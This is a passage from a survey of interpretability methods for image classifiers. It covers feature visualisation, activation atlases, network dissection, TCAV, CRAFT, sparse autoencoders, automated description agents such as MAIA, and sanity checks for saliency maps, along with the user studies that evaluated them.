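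This is a good example of how to use the method, partly because the first picture was misleading. The photographs resolved the question. However, the diversity term can itself cause errors, because forcing the images to differ sometimes adds irrelevant details. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as an example.

### Activation atlases

Networks mostly represent things with combinations of units. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image to activate a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit together, they got a black-and-white mosaic. A layer with hundreds of channels has far too many combinations to draw, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) shows only those that photographs produce.

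They ran a million training photographs through GoogLeNet. For each one they picked a random position in a layer and recorded the activations of all the channels there, which might be a list of 512 numbers. A program called UMAP then arranged the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. Carter and colleagues laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. If *v* is the average and *h* is the list of activations that the new image produces, the program maximises

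(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor rewards strong activation, and the second rewards activating the channels in the right proportions. A larger *n* gives the second factor more weight. The researchers also give each cell the label that its activations contribute to most, which they estimate by multiplying activations by gradients.

In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. The atlas can also be restricted to a single label. For "fireboat", the middle layers contain separate areas for windows, cranes and water. On their own, the windows are stronger evidence for "streetcar" than for "fireboat".

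When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures for the shark label looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected the network was using one detector for both the stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class and changed the label to the intended one about two times in five, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch.

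This is stronger evidence than the pictures, since the predictions could easily have failed. The evidence is also selective. Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons reveal no such patch, and patches designed by an optimisation program work far more reliably.

An atlas omits anything the sampled photographs don't contain, and a cell that is too large can average away an important feature. The layout also depends on the settings of the mapping program. Atlases of two slightly different networks can't be lined up, so they are a poor tool for a designer who wants to know what a change to the network did.

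The technique is still in use. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, with an added layer that predicts the type of tissue or cancer. The paper warns against reading the pictures as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides. To save computing time, it uses only one of the five models trained for cross-validation, so it doesn't show how much the pictures would change with a different training run.

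### Methods for larger networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but badly on bigger networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and measured the images' energy at each frequency (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). The images had far too much energy at high frequencies compared with real photographs. The recipe scaled those frequencies down, but this only slowed their build-up, and in a deep network they eventually dominated.

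Their method, MACO, fixes the energy instead. Every wave has a magnitude, *r*, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which is its position. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only for the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over these transformations. Fel and colleagues chose this split because experiments on human vision found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The program has half as many numbers to adjust and needs no λ. It uses only two kinds of transformation, cropping and added noise, while the older recipe needed about a dozen for some networks. It also averages the pixel gradients from the whole search, much as SmoothGrad does, and uses the result to fade out parts of the picture that had little effect.

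Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, it cannot produce a picture filled with regular, fine stripes, which has most of its energy at one frequency, even for a unit that responds to exactly that pattern. The way Fel and colleagues compare methods also has a problem. One of their scores measures how closely a picture resembles real images of its class. They exclude methods that use a generator because a generator would improve such scores automatically. By the same reasoning, a good score shows that a picture looks natural, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

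*VITAL* (2025) makes synthetic images more like real photographs by matching the distribution of their activations inside the network. It sorts the activations from each and matches them by rank, because matching only the averages would miss differences in how the values are spread. For example, if a channel has activations of 0, 1 and 5 in real photographs and 0, 2 and 4 in the synthetic image, both average 2, but VITAL would still push the 2 towards 1 and the 4 towards 5.

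According to *VITAL*, the target network classifies these pictures more accurately than MACO's, and the advantage over earlier methods is large when a different model, CLIP, evaluates them. Two user studies in which people related the pictures to labels or to other images also favoured VITAL. This suggests the pictures are easier to understand, but predicting a unit's response to a new photograph is a different task, and synthetic images did less well in the earlier studies that tested it.

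Researchers now often visualise something other than single units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to draw one picture for all the neurons that contributed to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) uses the older penalties and random transformations to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises such features in models that generate images. Visualising one feature produced human figures from different starting noise, and the dataset images that activated it also contained people. But image generators work in many steps, and the method produced only plain images at one of the three steps where this feature was most active.

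Researchers still disagree about regularisers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network, and that turning an image into a prompt for a text-guided generator loses information. It proposes a method called EnergyDPS as a replacement.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

For years researchers judged these images by looking at them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first test of whether the images help people understand the units in the middle of a network.

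A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it as little as possible. Between them were two new photographs, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. In one condition the reference images were synthetic, made with the 2017 method. In another they were photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers included as a simple baseline.

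The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any reference images, they were right about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore carried some information, but less than photographs that anyone could find by searching the dataset.

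In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs in the same arrangement. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a bad choice of channels was not the problem.

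The test may seem to favour photographs unfairly, since participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks treat natural images, which seems right for an audit. They also made the task as easy as they could by using photographs from the extremes of each channel's range.

That study did not settle the main argument for synthetic images, that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test of this argument. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Someone who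 knows that a unit detects a dog's eyes and not its whole face should be able to say which copy activates it more.

The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. The online participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, and between 66% and 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that covering the main object would matter. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave the right answer 63% of the time.

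Synthetic images and photographs each raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. The two researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the public. The squares were all one size, which limits how precisely the test can isolate a cause, but the results did not show the advantage over photographs that was supposed to justify making synthetic images.

### Are bigger models easier to read?

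The trouble might have been specific to GoogLeNet, since a larger network has more units and each could specialise in one thing. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated Borowski's task on 767 units from nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

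Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a useful difference. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all nine. The newest designs, including the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. A network trained to resist adversarial examples was a partial exception. Its synthetic images were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary version, as one would expect if adversarial patterns spoil such images, but they were still less helpful than photographs.

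The results were more worrying on a harder version of the task, in which the researchers took the test photographs for two of the networks from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more than almost any other image does. People's accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also dropped a lot with reference photographs, because they had learned to recognise little beyond a unit's most extreme responses.

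Zimmermann and colleagues used a version of the 2017 method, whose settings other researchers had mostly tuned for GoogLeNet, and adjusted only the most important settings for each network. They did not test MACO, a newer method that came out at about the same time as their study, so we can't judge it from their results for vision transformers. They also assumed that single units are the right things to interpret, which may be less true of some networks than others.

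### Whether synthetic and natural images take the same path

An image could help people predict a unit's responses even if it activates the unit in an unusual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens for GoogLeNet's label scores in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units before the output as a photograph of a cat does.

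For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and computed the correlation between the rankings for two images. They then rescaled the correlation so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. For example, if the correlation was 0.5 for photographs of the same class and 0.2 for photographs of different classes, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.23 would score 0.1.

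Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored about 0, meaning that a synthetic cat had no more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The gap extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, where one would expect paws and whiskers to produce a response in both synthetic images and photographs. Differences in only the earliest layers wouldn't matter much, because a picture can have odd colours and still show the right object.

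Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, which is a little too strong. The test covers one method, one network and images made for whole classes, so an image of a mid-level texture might do better. Photographs of cats also share backgrounds such as sofas and lawns, and a visualisation that left these out would lose some similarity even if it showed exactly what the network uses. Still, missing backgrounds are unlikely to explain a score near zero over so many layers.

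Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations depict almost anything while its outputs for ordinary photographs hardly change.

### What a maximum leaves out

In the third part of their paper, which is mathematical, they consider what you can conclude about a unit's response to some other image if a perfect visualisation gives you the images that activate the unit most and least, together with both activations.

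If you predict a unit's response to an image by guessing the value halfway between the unit's minimum and maximum, you will be wrong by at most half of its range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks, including trained ones, no other rule for predicting the response from the unit's visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same visualisation whose behaviour would make the rule fail. You also cannot be sure from the visualisation whether the response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

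Two units can have identical visualisations and still respond differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1, and one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units reach their minimum of 0 on the black image (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 on the white image (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

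A regulariser can help in a case this simple. With the squared penalty from earlier, the two searches would end at (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), which reveal the weights. This works because the units are linear, whereas a unit deep in a network can behave one way near the image the search found and quite differently elsewhere.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the 82% in Borowski's experiment. Real units are not the worst cases a mathematician can construct, and people can learn something about typical ones from the images that maximise their response. The theorem does rule out relying on the picture alone for an unfamiliar network, which is roughly an outside auditor's position.

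Images made to maximise a unit's response also exaggerate the features it responds to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. Encouragingly, the images followed the known order of the visual areas, from small, simple patterns to larger, more complex ones. But the images made for an area that responds to faces raised its predicted activity to about four times the level produced by a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as super-stimuli rather than typical examples.

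### Treating the pictures as guesses

People who use feature visualisation reasonably reply that a picture gives them a hypothesis to test. They guess from it what the unit detects, then check the guess in other ways, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did with the dog-fur unit. Those three wrote in 2017 that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Borowski and colleagues describe a wider "natural science" approach among these researchers, who study one network at length and make claims that others can try to refute.

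Researchers can check what a unit detects by looking at photographs that activate it, and these should include some that activate it moderately as well as those that activate it most. They can also examine and alter the network's weights, which provides evidence that the visualisation alone can't. If unit 143 detects fur, it should have positive weights from channels in the layer below that respond to short, fine strokes, and setting those weights to zero should weaken its response to dogs.

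If a guess must be checked against photographs and weights, as this reply accepts, the synthetic picture is not evidence an auditor can cite. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with other methods. Defenders of the technique have little reason to object. They can still argue that the pictures suggest guesses nobody would otherwise have made, and the baseball is a fair example. But that benefit is hard to measure, and participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion test did no better with synthetic images and photographs together than with photographs alone.

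Checking every unit with human participants would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, and they published their data partly to help others develop automated tests. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has a version in which the written instructions are to describe a feature in one sentence, then use that description to choose which of two images activates it more. The description is based on examples that include photographs with high and low activations, heat maps, and reconstructions of an image with the feature turned down and up. A reader can then compare what changes in the reconstructions with what the photographs have in common, as the developer needed to do for her watermark channel.

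## Naming the concepts inside an image model

A heat map can show which part of a photograph a classifier used as evidence, but not what it recognised there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map highlights the middle of the picture, which doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's method traces the mistake to two concepts, or properties people can name. These are dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow from a driveway.

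Concept methods look inside the network for a unit, or a combination of units, that corresponds to a concept such as dirt.

### Matching units with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to name units automatically. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit in a network, a program goes through these steps:

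1. Run every Broden image through the network and save the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Measure how well the marked pixels overlap with the pixels labelled for each concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the best overlap.

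The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

If a channel marks 100 pixels, the label "lettering" covers 80, and 60 are in both groups, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. This cutoff is less lax than it sounds because the threshold in step 2 limits how high the IoU can go. If sky covered 10% of the dataset's pixels, a unit that responded only to sky would mark 0.5% of them, so its IoU could not exceed 0.05. A low IoU can therefore mean either a poor match or a concept that takes up a lot of space.

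To check the names, the researchers showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. The method can't name anything missing from its dataset, so it would not find an agency's watermark unless somebody had labelled watermarks.

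In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-labelled images with a model that labels pixels automatically. They dissected a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. None of its training labels was "aeroplane", but unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. On photographs from ImageNet, a simple cut-off on the unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This is better evidence for the name than the IoU, because the ImageNet photographs were not used to choose the name.

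### Switching units off

A unit can respond to aeroplanes without affecting the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested for such effects in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images from random numbers. They named the units by overlap, as before, then forced a group of them to zero and looked for what had disappeared from the picture. They also forced the units on. The average causal effect is

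δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where s is the share of the image that the concept covers and E is the average over many images and positions. If trees cover 30% of the area with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. The researchers also scale the result by how common the concept is, to make rare concepts comparable with common ones.

In a GAN trained on pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings behind them. In images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs only got smaller. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. But 20 units may also have been too few, since the researchers counted 65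 units that matched sofas in a GAN for living rooms.

They also compared the automatic names with names people gave. One unit activated most strongly on sofas, so people who saw only its top 20 images called it "sofa". Dissection labelled it "ceiling" because it also responded to many ceilings across 1,000 images. Zimmermann and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used less extreme photographs.

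The 2020 study applied the same test to the scene classifier. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Switching them off reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Its accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. With only those 20 units left on in the layer, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. The network depended on these units, but the test doesn't establish that it did so for the reason their names suggest. Switching off a unit that responded to both snow and white walls would have caused a similar drop.

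### Testing a concept of one's own

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can define the concept herself. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The auditor collects some photographs with the watermark, perhaps 30, and a set of random photographs without it. A program records the activations of one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the watermark side.

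For each boat photograph *x*, the program then measures how fast the "boat" score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h computes the score from them, and ∇h is the gradient. If a layer had two units, with a gradient of (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The TCAV score is the fraction of boat photographs for which S is positive.

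Even a random set of pictures gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and discard the concept if its average score isn't significantly different from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was the most important for zebras.

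TCAV measures how often a concept raises the score, not by how much, so a concept that raises every score by a negligible amount gets the maximum value of 1. It also shares the plain gradient's problem with saturation. The concept's direction represents whatever the example pictures share, whether or not the auditor intended it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. If the auditor's watermarked examples all show the sea, her direction will partly represent the sea, so she should compare them with photographs of the sea that have no watermark.

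The best evidence for TCAV comes from networks that Kim and colleagues trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. Some of the captions were wrong. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had relied on the picture or the words. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, what they relied on varied with how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

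Fifty people then tried to work out the same thing from saliency maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The caption and the object were in different parts of the image, so this should have been an easy case for a heat map.

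### Letting the program find the concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut example, looks for concepts without being given any. It takes photographs to which the network gives a certain label, cuts them into random crops, and records a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

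A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, a particular mixture of channels. Each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose a layer has three channels, the concept "hull" is (2, 1, 0) and the concept "lettering" is (0, 1, 3). A crop with 1 unit of hull and 0.5 of lettering has activations of (2, 1.5, 1.5). The program is given only the activations for many crops, and searches for the concepts and amounts that best reproduce them. A person then names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

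If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's parts separately. In a test, people were shown five crops and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Lay people were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones.

To rank the concepts, the program multiplies their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the label's score Y varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

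Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other concepts fixed)] / Var(Y)

If Y were 2m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the first concept would account for 80% of the variance in Y and the second for 20%, because variance grows with the square of the effect. Unlike TCAV, this method measures the effects of large changes, and it includes effects that depend on which other concepts are present.

CRAFT locates a concept by applying an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the amount of that concept rather than to the label's score. This produces a separate heat map for each concept, which let Fel and colleagues point to the dirt and the ski trousers. Editing the trousers and seeing whether the score for "shovel" falls would test their explanation directly.

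Brown University's *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images* gives the example of the tench, a freshwater fish. The fish's torso accounts for 60% of the weight of the concepts behind the label. Another concept is a white man's face, because many photographs of tench show an angler holding up his catch. The tool revealed this spurious feature without anyone having to suspect it beforehand.

Fel and colleagues also measured whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers to new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves with a known bias, people predicted correctly about 94% of the time with CRAFT, 82% with Grad-CAM and 62% without an explanation. For two kinds of fox, however, people did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without any explanation (60%), and none of the other methods clearly helped. Another weakness of the factorisation is that different pairs of U and W can fit the same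 table, so another run might divide the same activations into different concepts.

### Why one unit responds to several things

Units that respond to unrelated things, such as Bau's unit for sofas and ceilings, are not unusual, and researchers call them polysemantic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe another that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The usual explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, and that it can share units among them because most of those things are absent from any one image.

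Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent cats, lighthouses and cars. It could use (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a lighthouse and (0.7, 0.7) for a car. The first unit would respond to both cats and cars, which have nothing in common. A photograph of a cat in front of a lighthouse would give (1, 1), which later layers might confuse with a car, but such photographs are rare. The network can therefore represent three concepts with two units and little risk of confusion, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

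Single units are much easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of units. In a 2017 study, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer in AlexNet with random mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer could undo, so the network's answers would stay the same. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and a deliberate search might find mixtures that are easier to interpret than single units.

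### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, like the one behind *SALVE*'s pictures, search for such directions. A basic version turns a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of features *z*, then uses *z* to compute a reconstruction *â*:

z = max(0, Ea + b) and â = Dz + c

where E, D, b and c are learned. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises using many features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the two-unit layer, the autoencoder could represent the car's (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of the cat feature plus 0.7 of the lighthouse feature, for a total of 1.4. With a separate car feature the total is only 1, so the penalty favours adding that feature. The autoencoder therefore needs more features than the layer has units.

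Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly for language models and have since applied them to vision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) tests them on two models used with medical scans and scores how far each feature responds to one kind of thing. The scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, a general vision model, and from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images. Networks with random weights scored 0.038 to 0.202. The paper concludes that both trained models score well above the random ones, but for BiomedParse this depends on the settings, since its lowest score is below the lowest random score.

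With only ten features, the autoencoders kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's, measured by ROC-AUC. The result is useful but less impressive than these percentages make it look, because guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. If the percentages are plain ratios and a full model scored 0.9, keeping 82.4% would mean scoring 0.74, and guessing would keep 56%.

Scores for how consistently a feature responds to a single concept are hard to trust. One kind uses a second network to turn the images that activate a feature into vectors, then measures how similar the vectors are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that these networks differ in how much their vectors all point in the same direction. If a network gives similar vectors for every image, even a feature that responds to both cats and cars will look consistent.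 *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds that researchers have lacked complex images with known concepts to test against.

It can be hard to tell whether a feature represents a single concept. In an example from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one feature of an autoencoder for bird photographs scored 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of cloudy sky, on a scale of 0 to 10. The feature may respond to two unrelated things, or to one thing, background without a bird. A feature also may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can function well without finding reproducible features, a problem that researchers have studied mostly in language models. An auditor who reports a "watermark feature" should therefore check that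 it appears in more than one training run.

### Programs that describe units

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand, so several programs now write the descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIT's MAIA, which, unlike most earlier programs, runs its own experiments. It uses a model that handles both images and text to write short programs, run them and revise its proposed description based on the results.

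*AnyBottle* (2026) uses the agent MAIA to label autoencoder features and lists the agent's tools. MAIA can retrieve the photographs that activate a unit most, generate images from a written prompt, edit existing images and measure the unit's response. It must give an answer after 25 rounds. In an experiment described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation of the unit it was testing rose. For the watermark channel, it could add lettering to a photograph of a boat, then add the same lettering to a photograph of a dog.

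Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. According to MIT, it also did better than baseline methods on units from several real vision models. But it can be unreliable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with a newer model, it failed at the first attempt to describe about 10 units in one network and 20 in another. The open models the paper tried often failed to write working code.

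### Scoring a description

The correct description of a real unit isn't known in advance, and researchers score proposed descriptions in many different ways. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem using a unit that responds only to pets. A common test is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" because it fits every pet. If the test instead takes images that fit the description and checks whether they activate the unit, "dog" gets a perfect score because every dog in the example is a pet. Intersection over union (IoU) penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. In their example with six images, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

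They turned this into two checks. One randomly removes half of the images that a correct description covers, and the other adds images it shouldn't cover. A sound score should fall both times. Of the 18 scores they tried, only five passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Network dissection's measure, IoU, is therefore sound in this respect, but human raters' 71% approval of its names is not strong evidence, because it came from the test that can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

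Mean activation difference also failed. It subtracts the unit's average activation on images without the concept from its average on images with it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs have a watermark, and a unit outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The correct description scores 1. A description that covers only half of the watermarks still scores 0.9995, because the 50 photographs it misses barely raise the average of the 99,950 counted as lacking the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's score as a variant of this measure. MAIA's version uses generated images, so these figures don't apply to it. Even so, its reported advantage over other methods would be more convincing with a score that passes both checks.

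Even a sound formula can mislead if the test images are badly chosen. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) scores descriptions with F1, which combines precision and recall, using images that activate a feature as positives and random images as negatives. Giving the describing model heat maps as well as images typically raised F1 by about 0.2. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn against mixing top images with random ones, and the watermark unit illustrates the problem. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 photographs contain text, including the 100 with the watermark. The description "contains text" is far too broad, and its F1 over the whole set is below 0.1. In a test with 50 watermarked and 50 random photographs, only about one of the random ones would contain text, so its F1 would be about 0.99.

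*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still criticises many methods for not checking whether a unit encodes the concept in its description. Agreement with human experts doesn't fully verify a description either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse parts of language models, finds that apparent agreement with human-written explanations can hide deeper problems. These scores also cover only which images activate a unit, not whether the unit affects the label.

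## Testing whether attribution maps reflect the model

The boat example states what the classifier relied on, so the engineer's heat map is clearly wrong. With a real network, nobody knows what it relied on, so researchers have to compare the map with a substitute. They might use the map from a network that has learned nothing, the drop in the network's score when pixels are removed, or an artificial image whose designer knows which pixels contain the answer.

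### Destroying what the network has learned

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on a model's weights. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output layer and continuing until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they computed a new map and measured its similarity to the original.

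"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps depend on the labels by shuffling the labels of the training images and training networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

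The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that such methods had performed very well on other measures. Adebayo and colleagues found that their maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

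Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the map still showed the bird's shape after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

This can happen even in an image of four pixels with values (0, 0, 0.9, 1). Suppose the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.6) and a random network's gradient is (−0.7, 0.4, −0.5, 0.9). Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 0.72, −0.6) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.45, 0.9) for the random one. A heat map that displays only the size of each number highlights the last two pixels for both networks, because those pixels are bright. The maps would be clearly different if positive and negative numbers had different colours. Adebayo and colleagues warn that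 an analyst who judges by eye could easily accept maps from a network trained on random labels.

### What passing and failing mean

Later researchers accepted the principle but questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects to the choice of images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, and a random network's map may do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method were sound.

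They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network.

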